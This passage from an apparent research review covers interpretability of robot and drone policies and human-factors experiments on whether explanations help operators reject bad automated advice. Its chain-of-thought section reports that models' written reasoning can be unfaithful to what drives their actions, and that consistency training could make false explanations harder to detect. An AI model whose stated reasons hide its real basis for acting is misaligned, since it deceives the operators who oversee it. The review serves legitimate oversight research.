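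To choose which features to test, they find moments when the hand's path changes, group similar moments (such as grasps or releases), and rank features by how sharply they change at those moments. In OpenVLA, silencing the top features one at a time cut the average success rate from 68% to 49%, while silencing random features had no effect. The result for π0.5 was less informative. In the part of the network that generates movements, silencing almost any highly ranked feature brought success close to zero, whichever ranking they used, so these failures are weak evidence of what any particular feature represents.

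Smaller changes were more informative. Strengthening one feature by 50% made the simulated arm lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher in one task, and strengthening another made it lift the bowl 7.2 centimetres higher in a second task. Every trial succeeded. One of the two features came from the random sample, so the ranking had missed a useful feature. On a physical arm that had to approach either red or yellow poker-style chips, suppressing a feature in the last layer moved the hand away from the chips named in the instruction. Jin and colleagues kept these changes small because larger ones could make the arm lurch towards people nearby. They leave the problem of reliably controlling which chips the arm approaches for future work.

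Some quantities don't fit in one direction. A hand's position has three coordinates, and an ordinary autoencoder tends to split it into many features that each cover one region. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) instead gives each feature a block of three numbers. In one test, the instruction named one object, and the researchers changed the features that represent its name to make the robot pick up another. The robot put the other object in a basket in 93% of 60 trials with blocks and in 75% with ordinary, single-direction features. The paper doesn't specify whether these trials used a physical arm. Ordinary features did better when the researchers changed the features of the camera image instead. They reproduced 97% of the intended effect in new situations, compared with 85% for blocks, although almost twice as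 many features had to be changed.

The same paper traces a behaviour back to the training data that produced it, which may be the most useful result for engineers. One block became active when an arm recovered from a missed grasp. The researchers searched about 75,000 recorded episodes for moments when the block was active, then retrained π0.5 so that it did not learn from those moments, which made up 1.4% of the training data. When someone closed the gripper by hand before a grasp, the retrained robot took several times as long to reopen it. The paper gives two sets of figures for this increase, from 3.1 to 12.9 seconds and from 1.9 to 14.3 seconds. The retrained robot still completed all 20 ordinary trials on a physical arm. In principle, engineers could search a drone's training flights in the same way for those that led it to cut across streets.

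### Arms are not drones

One search for comparable work on aerial machines found no study of the features inside a flight policy. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a network that classifies pictures of aircraft but doesn't fly one. *Understanding visual attention beehind bee-inspired UAV navigation* (2025) examines which parts of the visual input guide a simulated drone, which is a question about attribution rather than internal features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), the closest work on a vehicle, applies sparse autoencoders to a network that plans a car's path, and examines whether the features match the car's motion and whether changing them alters its behaviour.

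The results for robot arms may not carry over to drones. They don't even carry over from one arm model to another, as OpenVLA and π0.5 show. A bad edit is also more dangerous on a drone. OpenVLA's arm stopped when the edited layer was slightly wrong, which is harmless on a table, but a drone falls if its motor commands drop to zero. Researchers would therefore have to do most of this work in simulators. MonoRace's small policy seems a sensible place to start, since engineers already have a simulator for it.

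### "I expected this"

A world model offers a more direct kind of explanation. Suppose the blood drone uses one to predict the result of each route before it chooses. Its predictions might be "street: 6 minutes, 12% charge on arrival, about 40 people below" and "river: 9 minutes, 5% charge, 2 people below". An operator can see from these what the drone predicted it would gain by taking the river, without knowing how the network works.

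Engineers can also check such an explanation against what happens. If the drone arrives with 1% charge instead of the predicted 5%, the world model was wrong about the battery, and they know which part to correct. If the prediction was right and the choice still looks bad, they should examine the reward. They can't separate these two faults with an attribution, because it gives no expected result to compare with the flight.

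As with the table of predicted rewards, though, the prediction faithfully explains a choice only if the drone made it by comparing predictions. SkyDreamer has flown on a real drone, but its policy doesn't compare alternative futures in flight, and the predictions used to train it are too short to justify a route. Its readable estimates of position and speed can explain a turn made in the wrong place, but that explanation is more about where the drone estimated it was than about what it predicted would happen.

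Most of what a world model predicts is also hard to read. Predicting every pixel of every future camera image is slow, so many world models predict a compressed code, a short list of numbers that keeps what was useful in training. Engineers can train a decoder to turn the code back into a picture, but the decoder adds details that aren't in the code. If the code contains nothing about pedestrians and the decoder was trained on pictures of quiet streets, it could show the operator a clear picture of an empty street that the world model never predicted.

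*Beyond Task Success* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to the code itself, rather than to the picture, in robot models that predict a future along with their actions. A classifier trained on hand-checked examples sorts the features by patterns such as how often each one switches on and how long it stays on. For driving models, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a simpler tool, a linear probe, which estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of a layer's numbers. It extracts the model's predictions about surrounding vehicles and links errors in them to the car's own planning. That link matters because a probe can also find information that the network never uses, as Grant and colleagues found with instructions.

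Even a readable prediction can be wrong, and small errors grow when a planner uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. If a world model makes 90 predictions for one second of flight and each adds an error of 2 centimetres to the left, the predicted position is off by 1.8 metres at the end of that second. Choosing the route with the highest predicted reward makes the problem worse, because that route is more likely than most to be one whose risks the model underestimates. The expectation that the drone reports with the most confidence may therefore be its least accurate prediction.

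### Reasons written before the movement

Some vision-language-action models write a few sentences describing the scene, the goal and the next step before they act. An operator can read this text, called chain-of-thought reasoning, without special tools. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the central problem with this reasoning the embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap, a mismatch between the written plan and the physical result of the actions.

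*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model selects its action. Reasoning text can be functional without being faithful. For instance, learning to write about people in the street might make a drone better at detecting them, even if its choice of route doesn't depend on the sentence it has just written.

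The most direct test is to change the text and nothing else. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, did this with DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes new text before each run of ten actions. They replaced the name of an object with another name, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box", either in the instruction or in the model's own reasoning. They ran 600 simulated episodes in each of four conditions, on ten tabletop tasks:

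| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success compared with normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | (normal runs) |
| Correct | Names the wrong object | 20.8 points lower |
| Names the wrong object | Written from that instruction | 85.8 points lower |
| Names the wrong object | Written from the correct instruction | 38.0 points lower |

The last two rows have the same false instruction and differ only in the text. Correct text recovered 47.8 of the 85.8 points, and all ten tasks improved, so the text does influence the arm. But the remaining gap was 38 points, while Trinh and colleagues had predicted 5 to 15. Much of the false instruction's influence apparently reaches the movements without passing through the text, so an operator who reads the text sees only some of what determines the action.

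Part of the gap may come from the method. When the researchers reinserted the model's own text unchanged, its next action still changed slightly, and they did not measure how this affects success. The choice of tasks also increases the text's influence. All ten tasks share one scene, so the arm can identify its task only from words. In the other three sets of tasks, where the scene reveals more of the goal, wrong text did less damage. Grant and colleagues found much the same with instructions, which most of their models largely ignored when the camera image made the task obvious. A drone that sees a single landing pad might descend to it regardless of its text.

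*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) summarises the same line of experiments as showing that DeepThinkVLA's actions depend on the objects named in the text, but not on spatial terms or the order of the steps. If a drone's model worked this way, "pass left of the church, then descend" would be reliable only about the church, though the operator would probably care more about "left" and "then".

Models also differ in how closely their actions follow their written reasoning. Trinh and colleagues cite a test that gave another model, GraspVLA, reasoning text that didn't match its instructions. The model followed the text in 94% of trials and never followed the instructions. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people corrected a robot's written reasoning and raised its success rate on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. Such corrections work because the robot's actions depend on the text,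 but this dependence is also a security problem, since anyone who can alter the text can misdirect the machine.

The evidence that a model's text is linked to its actions is weaker for cars. Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model, on 200 scenes. One had learned only from examples, and the other had also been trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate paths. The second version often predicted better paths even where its text was no better, or worse. This shows that good driving is not evidence of good reasoning. The text may still have had some effect, since nobody edited it to see whether the paths changed.

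Foutter and colleagues' remedy is a critic, a separate model that checks whether the text matches the scene, whether each step follows from the one before, and whether the path carries out the stated reason. They used the critic's score as a reward to retrain the model. The retrained model scored 4% higher on faithfulness than one trained to make its text agree with its actions, and 18% higher than one trained only for accurate paths. In scenes altered with image-editing software, it responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model to rare changes. The altered scenes are the better evidence because they test whether the action changes when the stated reason does. The critic checks only consistency, and Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can write perfectly consistent text while calculating its action in another way, so training for consistency could make a false explanation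 harder to spot.

*When Reasoning Helps Action* runs the check while the model is operating. Its monitor, TRUST, uses the camera image and the first part of the text to predict whether the finished reasoning will be correct, and steers the model towards better reasoning before it acts. On a drone, a monitor like this could help with a decision that allows time for writing, such as the choice between the street and the river. It would prevent a bad choice only if the drone's route depended on the text. Engineers can test that beforehand by swapping "river" for "street" in the text and seeing whether a simulated drone changes course.

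## Do explanations help operators reject bad advice?

An operator who has to approve a drone's choices can accept a bad recommendation, which researchers call misuse, or reject a good one, which they call disuse. Misuse is usually more dangerous. Even a perfectly faithful explanation is useful only if it prevents some of these mistakes.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people choose a simulated uncrewed vehicle (a drone, ground vehicle or boat) for a mission. Software recommends a vehicle or plan, and the participant accepts it or picks the alternative. The researchers decide beforehand which recommendations will be wrong, vary how much of the software's reasoning the screen shows, and count how often participants accept good advice and reject bad advice.

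### Three levels of transparency

Many of these screens follow a 2014 model by Chen and colleagues of what an operator should know about a machine. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, a review for Australia's defence science agency, traces the model to a theory of how people such as pilots keep track of a situation. They notice what is there, understand what it means and predict what will happen next. Chen and colleagues apply the same steps to the operator's knowledge of the machine:

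- Level 1 covers the machine's goal, its current state and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning, including constraints, risks and trade-offs between alternatives.
- Level 3 covers the projected outcome, including how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain the prediction is.

For the blood drone, a level 1 display might read "flying to the hospital along the river". Level 2 could add that the street route is faster but passes over more people. Level 3 would also show a predicted arrival in 9 minutes with 5% charge left, and a warning that a stronger headwind could use up that charge.

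Experimenters usually add the levels one at a time, but Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may not need all three, only the proposed action and its projected outcome. Designers also interpret the levels differently, so the fullest "high transparency" display shows predicted outcomes in some experiments and uncertainties in others.

### Telling good advice from bad

The hit rate is the share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects. Neither rate is enough by itself, because an operator who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate and never catches an error. Signal detection theory uses both rates to measure how well the operator tells good advice from bad (sensitivity, d′) and, separately, how inclined the operator is to agree (bias, c).

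Suppose an operator handles 100 missions with a basic display and another 100 with a fuller one. In each set, 75 recommendations are correct and 25 are wrong (the numbers are invented):

| | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 60 of 75 | 68 of 75 |
| Bad advice rejected | 15 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Right decisions | 75 of 100 | 83 of 100 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.10 | 1.57 |
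| Bias c | −0.29 | −0.53 |

The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how good it is. Good advice tends to make a better impression than bad advice, but the two overlap, and each follows a bell curve. The operator accepts whatever looks better than some cut-off. Sensitivity is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. Bias is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks, and a negative number means that the operator accepts advice readily. The formulas are

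d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The false alarm rate is the share of bad recommendations that the operator accepts, here 10 of 25, or 0.40. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25. With the basic display, d′ is 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.10, and c is −(0.84 − 0.25)/2, or about −0.29. The fuller display raises the hit rate to 0.907, which has a z of 1.32, so d′ becomes 1.57 and c becomes −0.53.

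The operator accepts 10 bad recommendations with either display. c changes only because they accept more good recommendations with the fuller display, so the change doesn't show that this display made them complacent. The fuller display does no harm in this case, but it also doesn't help the operator reject bad recommendations, and accepting one could make a drone fall on someone.

It is sensible to lean somewhat towards accepting advice when most of it is good. Someone who accepted every recommendation would make 75 right decisions out of 100, as many as the operator made by studying the basic display. With a d′ of 1.10, the cut-off that gives the most right decisions is c = −1.0, where the operator would reject only about 8 of the 25 bad recommendations. A more cautious cut-off makes sense if accepting a bad recommendation is worse than rejecting a good one. If it is three times as bad,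 the best value of c is zero.

### Early experiments disagree

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, found that explanations helped operators both reject bad advice and accept good advice. Participants defended a base by sending out unmanned vehicles, and for each mission the software offered a preferred plan and an alternative. They completed eight missions with a basic display, eight with a display that added the software's reasoning, and eight with a display that added both the reasoning and uncertainties, such as how fog might affect a vehicle's speed. In three of every eight missions, the preferred plan was wrong because of outside information, such as an intelligence report.

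According to Bhaskara, adding the reasoning to the basic display raised the hit rate from 76% to 87%, and adding the uncertainties as well raised it only to 89%. The correct rejection rate rose from 55% to 67%, and then to 81%. Calculated roughly from these averages, d′ rose from about 0.8 with the basic display to 2.1 with the fullest, while the bias toward agreement shrank slightly, with c moving from −0.29 to −0.17. Neither workload nor response time increased. However, each participant saw only three bad recommendations per display, so a single decision could change a person's correct rejection rate by 33 points.

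*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) compared a similar set of displays in a later base-defence experiment. Participants again performed better when the display included reasoning and uncertainties, and their trust matched the software's reliability more closely. They didn't report significantly more workload, but they took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read.

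Adding more information to an explanation can also undo its benefit. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues (2016) in which participants guided a convoy and software suggested changes of route. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the software gave its reason, such as dense fog in the area. When it also gave the time of the fog report, most of that benefit disappeared. Wright and colleagues thought the time made the situation more ambiguous.

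*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) on managing several unmanned vehicles. With greater transparency, participants were more inclined to agree with the advice, rejected less of the bad advice and were worse at telling it from good advice.

### A display that shows the mistake

Tatasciore and colleagues gave 131 students 200 missions each. In each mission, the student chose between two vehicles that differed in arrival time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. The screen showed the weight of each factor (for instance, 80%, 10% and 10%), and a map showed conditions such as rain and the size of their effects. A condition affected a vehicle only if it lay on that vehicle's path. The software recommended one vehicle, and the student had 25 seconds to accept it or choose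 the other. The recommendation was right in 75% of missions, and students knew the software was only reasonably reliable.

In 100 of the missions, the display showed little of the software's reasoning beyond how important each quality was. In the other 100, it also showed bar graphs of the software's score for each vehicle on each quality. Symbols above each bar marked the conditions the software had included. If the map showed rain on a vehicle's path but no rain symbol appeared above its bar, the software had missed the rain. If the symbol had the wrong number, the software had miscalculated the rain's effect. The researchers also put harmless errors into 10% of the missions with correct advice, so that students couldn't simply reject every recommendation in which they spotted an error.

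The correct rejection rate did not improve, even though the display seemed very well suited to helping students catch bad advice. The hit rate rose by 0.70 standard deviations among students who saw no confidence ratings and by 0.57 among those who did. Sensitivity therefore rose, and bias moved towards agreement, much as in the invented case. With the fuller display, students also decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the software more. Tatasciore and colleagues cite two earlier experiments from their laboratory in which better sensitivity also came more from accepting good advice than from rejecting bad advice.

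The display's design may partly explain this. When the software miscalculated, the graphs showed the incorrect scores and could mark the wrong vehicle as the better one. A student who looked only at the graphs would see support for the recommendation whether it was right or wrong. To find the error, the student had to compare the graphs with the map, which takes effort and usually confirms that the advice was good.

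The blood drone's operator would have the same problem if the drone relied on the old map, which doesn't show the festival. The operator would have to look at the river, because reading the drone's reasons more carefully wouldn't help.

This may be why Mercado and colleagues got a better result. The explanations in their experiment were always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Participants had just read the information that made the plan wrong in a separate message, so they could notice that the software's reasons left it out. The fullest display also listed doubts about the plan, whereas the bar graphs mainly supported the recommendation. But nobody has compared the two designs in one experiment, and they differ in other ways too.

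### Explanations without recommendations

People may also miss errors because a recommendation gives them less reason to check. Some researchers therefore suggest showing operators the software's analysis and leaving the choice to them. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), using a version of the same task with 142 students. One group saw no extra information, another saw the calculated scores, and a third also saw how the software had calculated them. Everyone completed 60 missions with recommendations, which were right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without. After each choice, students who saw extra information also had to say whether it was accurate.

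They judged it correctly in 94% of missions without recommendations and 93% with them. The difference is statistically significant and in the predicted direction, but one percentage point is a weak argument for removing the recommendations. With recommendations, students were faster and chose the right vehicle in 89% of missions, compared with 85% without.

In separate comparisons planned in advance, Gegoff and colleagues found that the extra information improved the choice of vehicle only when a recommendation came with it. This result is less certain than it looks, because their test of whether recommendations changed the effect of the information found no significant difference. As in the 2024 experiment, the extra information improved sensitivity and moved students towards agreement.

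Students also took longer to make correct choices when they had extra information, averaging 17.8 seconds rather than 14.2. But those who saw the full calculation took 15.7 seconds, while those who saw only the calculated scores took 19.9, so putting more information on a screen does not always slow operators down. The symbols in the full calculation may have saved students from working out where each score came from.

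The 93% figure also shows that students could usually detect an error in the software's calculation when someone asked them to look for one. Before approving a route, a drone operator could be required to answer a similar question, such as whether the display includes everyone visible in the camera image. The experiment doesn't show whether asking the question makes people check more, because every student with extra information had to answer it. Students had up to 60 seconds to choose a vehicle, and an operator may have less time if the drone is low on battery.

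### Showing the machine's confidence

If operators can't check every recommendation carefully, a confidence rating might show them which ones need a careful check. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this by giving about half of their 131 students a rating with every recommendation. Recommendations rated "highly" confident were right 90% of the time, and those rated "somewhat" confident were right 60% of the time. The researchers explained these percentages in training.

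Students used the ratings. When the software was only somewhat confident, they rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, took longer to decide and reported more workload. They were more suspicious than when it was highly confident, but no better at telling good advice from bad. The two ratings appeared equally often and their effects roughly cancelled out, so students with ratings did no better overall than students without them. The fuller display didn't help students use the ratings either, although they might have been expected to check the graphs when the rating was low.

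Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in which pilots received advice about ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw changing confidence ratings accepted less bad advice than pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability. But the system's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting all of it, which some said they did. This strategy fails when low-confidence advice is right 60% of the time, because most of the advice the operator rejects will be good.

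*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) tested confidence ratings on a different task. Students steered a simulated ship to avoid a collision while software recommended which way to turn, and half of the 56 students saw the software's confidence as a percentage. The ratings had no significant effect on trust, safety or how often students followed the advice. Students who saw the ratings accepted wrong advice 61% of the time, compared with 51% for the others. That difference could easily be chance, but it is no evidence that the ratings helped students catch errors.

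The percentages also understated how much the software's reliability varied. On difficult problems, the display showed 65% to 69% confidence, but the software was right 59% of the time. On easy problems, it showed 75% to 80%, but the software was always right. Students in both groups followed the advice less often on difficult problems, so the feedback after each turn may have given them much of the information that the ratings could have provided. The result is stronger evidence against this rating than against confidence ratings in general.

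Pharmer and colleagues had more success in another experiment, with 72 students, when they explained beforehand that the software took into account the rules for passing other ships. Students followed correct advice to turn left, against the usual rule, 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier experiment. They also accepted wrong advice less often, 68% of the time rather than 85%. Explaining the method in advance may help people reject bad advice as well as accept good advice. But the researchers also changed the software's method between the experiments, and each student saw only four wrong recommendations, so it is unclear how much the explanation contributed.

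Pharmer and colleagues also found in that experiment that trust only weakly predicts behaviour. Differences in how much students said they trusted the software accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how often they followed it (a correlation of 0.45). Even if operators trust a new drone display more, its designer still has to measure which advice they accept.

### What the reviews add

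van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments published between 2000 and January 2021. The general trend favoured transparency. Operators tended to perform better and understand the situation better when they responded to proposals or supervised a machine that they could override. The benefits were less clear when they only watched. Only two of the experiments found higher mental workload.

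The review compares the direction of results but does not pool effect sizes. Only six of the 17 experiments asked people to respond to proposals, as a drone operator does when approving a route, and fewer than six reported correct rejections separately. The favourable trend is therefore stronger evidence that transparency helps in general than that it helps people catch errors.

Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) pooled effect sizes in a meta-analysis that covered both normal operation and automation failures. They found that transparency made people working with automation faster and more accurate. Pharmer and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy as large in one passage and as small to medium in another, so its size is uncertain from their account. The meta-analysis also found that transparency made people depend more on automation. When the machine is better than the person, greater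 dependence improves average accuracy even if the person never catches another error, so we can't tell from the gain in accuracy whether operators became better at rejecting bad advice.

### From students to drone operators

Van de Merwe and colleagues found that 12 of the 17 experiments they reviewed used people without expertise in the task, often university students. Tatasciore and colleagues reply that studies with experts, including soldiers and ship navigators, have generally supported transparency. But in one experiment in the review, licensed nuclear operators supervised automation that ran a whole plant, and extra displays of its activities made them worse at detecting when the process deviated from normal. Displays for individual components had improved detection in the same series of experiments. An experienced drone operator may notice errors that a student would miss, but a fuller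 display may still not help them.

The tasks are also much simpler than operating a drone. Students chose between two vehicles, with nothing else to do, and found out after each mission whether they had been right. A real operator may be watching several aircraft, and may never find out whether a rejected route would have been safe. Without that feedback, it is harder to learn when the machine tends to be wrong. The similar results from Tatasciore, Gegoff and their colleagues come from one laboratory using versions of one task, so they may partly reflect how that task works.

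A more basic difference is that the bar graphs showed the software's true calculation. The researchers wrote the calculation, planted the errors and drew the graphs to match, so a missing rain symbol always meant that the software had ignored the rain. No neural network comes with such a display, and attributions and written reasons can both misrepresent what influenced a choice. The students' explanations were more reliable than any a learned policy can currently provide, yet the students still rejected no more of the bad advice, so less faithful explanations seem unlikely to do better.

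The recommendations in these experiments were also wrong far more often than those of a system people would put into service. Tatasciore and colleagues used an error rate of 25%, and Mercado and colleagues used 37.5%. Frequent errors provide enough data for researchers but also give participants a good reason to check the recommendations.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when errors are less common. Its 193 participants, mostly students, used software that was reliable in either 65% or 90% of missions, with a medium or high level of transparency. People with the less reliable software tended to reject good advice, and high transparency eliminated that tendency. People with the more reliable software tended to accept bad advice, and high transparency did not prevent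 it, probably because they had stopped examining the explanations closely enough to notice errors.

Even 90% is low for a drone that flies over people. Suppose a drone makes 1,000 recommendations and one is wrong. An operator who behaved as in the invented case with the fuller display would reject about 93 good recommendations for a 60% chance of catching the bad one. Unless an accident were far worse than 93 unnecessary delays, the operator would do better to accept everything. If an accident is that much worse, the operator has to keep checking even though nearly every check finds nothing wrong. An experiment with 200 missions can't show whether an explanation helps people keep checking under those conditions.

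## What should a drone tell its operator, and when?

An operator who rarely finds an error has little reason to study the screen for long, so what it shows in the first few seconds matters a great deal. Designers can show all of the drone's reasons or only a few, either before or after the operator decides.

### Before or after the decision

COGLE, a research project on explaining autonomous drones, used simulated aircraft that carry supplies to field units in the mountains. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes its task, in which a person has to work out which of two AI-controlled drones is better for each mission. The software produces three kinds of explanation. "What" explanations compare what each drone does on the mission. "Why" explanations trace the difference to what each drone is good at, which the researchers established through counterfactual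 experiments. "Where" explanations mark risks on a map so the person can interpret the flight plans.

Suppose the hospital had two drones for the blood flight. The "what" might be that one follows the river and the other crosses the street. The "why" might be that the river drone flies badly in gusts between buildings, and the "where" would mark the cranes beside the street.

COGLE's user study tested whether people would learn to pick the better drone by themselves, so participants chose a drone before seeing the explanations. The explanations had only a small effect, and participants did not learn to judge complex missions as well as the AI pilots did. Terrain, goals and flight decisions combine differently on each mission, so understanding why a drone performed badly on one may not help much on the next.

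Stefik and colleagues concluded that people would benefit more from explanations given before the decision. This is plausible because the operator then has to understand only the current mission, rather than work out a general rule. But the study tested only explanations given after the decision. In the vehicle-choice experiments, students saw the software's reasons before choosing and mainly became better at accepting good advice. Earlier explanations may be more useful without making bad recommendations easier to spot.

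An operator may also need more than one kind of explanation. At Oregon State University, 124 people watched software control a tank in a computer game. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted which part of the map the tank would attack, then saw what it did. Some also saw a saliency map, some saw bars for the different rewards the software expected, and others saw both or neither. Neither kind of explanation was clearly better than the other, but only the people who saw both were significantly better than those with no explanation at describing how the software worked.

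Those participants had two hours, but an operator whose drone is losing height has far less time. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review that covers 20 papers on explanations, reports that explanations sometimes increased mental effort and slowed people down, particularly when several kinds appeared at once. A second explanation may only delay the operator's decision.

### Four drones at once

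A person on the loop often has no recommendation to approve and must first notice that a drone has changed its behaviour, perhaps while other drones are changing theirs.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied this question with an emergency-response system in which one person supervises several search drones. When a drone detects mist, it flies lower and slower to keep its view of the ground. If it detects a person, it stops searching and follows them. In the first version of the display, each such change opened a box showing the drone's action, the reason for it and the resulting changes in speed and height. When 26 students reviewed recordings of missions, 83% could not understand or check all the events that happened at the same time.

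The researchers then put a short message next to each drone on the map, giving both the event and the response. They moved camera images into the larger box so that an operator could check the drone's report without searching the screen. That box opened only when the drone's confidence was low.

In a test of the new display, 78 crowd workers without drone expertise each watched one recording of about 90 seconds, and seven people with drone experience watched all five recordings. In two of the recordings, one drone reported mist while another reported a person. Of the crowd workers who saw only short messages, 64% understood both events and the drones' responses, compared with 48% of those who also saw the detailed boxes.

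This result only weakly supports using short messages. Each recording had about 16 crowd workers on average, so the gap amounts to two or three people. The short messages also didn't make the task feel easier. Median workload scores were 86 with short messages and 84.5 with detailed ones, while the two recordings with a single event scored 66 and 72.5. The number of simultaneous events seems to have mattered more than message length.

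A more serious weakness is that the rule for opening the detailed box relies on the drone's confidence, which is a poor guide to how much evidence the operator needs. The drone will not flag a mistake it is confident about. In one recording, a drone reported mist that wasn't there. Because its confidence was high, the display left out the box with the camera images, and only two of the seven experts noticed the error.

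In another recording, a drone followed an object it had mistaken for a person, and five of the seven experts believed that someone was there. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more inclined to accept the drones' errors, but their experiment can't establish this because nobody watched the missions without explanations. Of the crowd workers who saw that recording, 81% looked at the drone's video or mentioned wanting to, and there were ten complaints that objects in the video were hard to recognise, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the viewers' mistake.

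Operators responded much better when a drone needed them to do something specific. One recording included a mechanical failure, and the display showed a blinking controller icon with a message that the drone needed manual control. All but one of the experts noticed and said they would have taken over.

### Would a better picture help?

In *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction*, Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues (2023) tested whether sharper images help people recognise what a drone has filmed. They recruited 120 people online to send a simulated swarm to search a park and decide whether each picture it returned showed a casualty or something else, such as an animal. One group could also request a high-resolution picture, but had to wait for a free drone to fly to the spot, take the picture and return.

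People who could request better pictures reported more workload and trusted the swarm more, but they did not correctly identify significantly more casualties. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult pictures, and nine people who tried them beforehand classified only 64% correctly, so there was room to improve. Waiting for the better pictures may have offset their benefit, since participants had eight minutes for each of two searches and on average found and classified 11.5 of the 20 targets. The result might differ in an hour-long search, or with a camera that sent its best image at once.

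The option to request better evidence apparently made people trust the swarm more, although they performed no better. On the blood flight, a button marked "show river bank" could similarly reassure an operator even if they never press it.

### Deciding what to leave out

With ten drones in the air, software has to drop some messages, and designers have to choose the rule it follows. *The Quest of Parsimonious XAI* (Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem with simulated delivery drones. Each drone sends its explanations to an assistant program, which combines and filters them before the operator sees them.

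In their earlier experiments, one group saw no explanations, another saw detailed ones and a third saw a filtered selection. Explanations helped people understand what the drones were doing. Participants preferred more detail until it overwhelmed them, and filtering then helped. For the filter, each drone gave its messages fixed priorities, and the assistant removed everything below a set level, whatever else was happening.

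The newer design adapts to the situation. It also includes contrastive explanations, which compare what the drone is doing with what the operator would have expected. For example, the message "drone 4 is going to the charging station" becomes "drone 4 is going to the charging station rather than collecting the nearby package, because its battery is low". The second message explains why the drone didn't collect the package, which the operator is likely to wonder about, but it takes longer to read.

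The assistant therefore counts the waiting explanations and compares the count with three thresholds. If the count is above the lowest threshold, the assistant shortens contrastive explanations to ordinary ones. Above the middle threshold, it instead reduces the number of explanations by merging or dropping some. Above the highest, it does both. Theory doesn't provide values for these thresholds, so designers have to find them by testing people.

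A filter like this can remove contrastive explanations just when the operator has the most reason to ask why a drone did one thing rather than another. The drones generate these explanations when something unexpected happens, such as a missing package or a weak battery, but if several things go wrong together, the count rises and the assistant removes the contrasts. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang suggest ranking explanations by how uncertain the drone's action is and how much harm it could do. Under that rule, the operator would see a full explanation for a drone that starts following a possible victim, but only an icon for one that slows down for mist. The operator might then miss the mist, which Agrawal and Cleland-Huang accept as a necessary tradeoff.

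No experiment has compared these two filters, and the evidence for filtering comes mainly from what people report. Mualla and colleagues designed their newer experiment for 90 volunteers in three groups, who watched videos of the simulation and completed a questionnaire. The busiest video had ten drones, 27 packages and nine unexpected situations in 95 seconds. Participants couldn't intervene, so the experiment can show whether a crowded display confuses people but not whether they would have stopped the right drone.

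### Letting the operator choose

Another solution is to let the operator choose how much detail to see. An operator who opens an explanation presumably wants it, so they may read it more carefully than one that appears automatically.

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with their laboratory's vehicle-choice task in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students. The software was right in 80% of missions. Each student completed 50 missions with a basic display, 50 with a fuller one, and 50 with a choice between the two.

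Students chose the fuller display in only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it appeared immediately and carried no penalty. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 students never opened it and 12 opened it every time. Students were no better at telling good advice from bad when they could choose than with either fixed display. In the first experiment, they reported a higher workload when they had to choose.

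The fuller display did not significantly improve that ability even when students always had it, so they may have had little to gain by choosing to open it. But when Tatasciore and colleagues pooled these results with those of four earlier experiments from their laboratory, they found that the fuller display did, on average, help people accept good advice, though not reject bad advice. Students who left it closed therefore probably missed some of that help.

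In the first experiment, students tended to open the fuller display for missions they thought were harder, which is more useful for a designer to know than how often they opened it on average. They rated each mission's difficulty before choosing a display, and the missions for which they opened the fuller one averaged 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the others. The stakes made almost no difference. Students opened it in 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, even though a mistake in a high-risk mission cost them more of their bonus.

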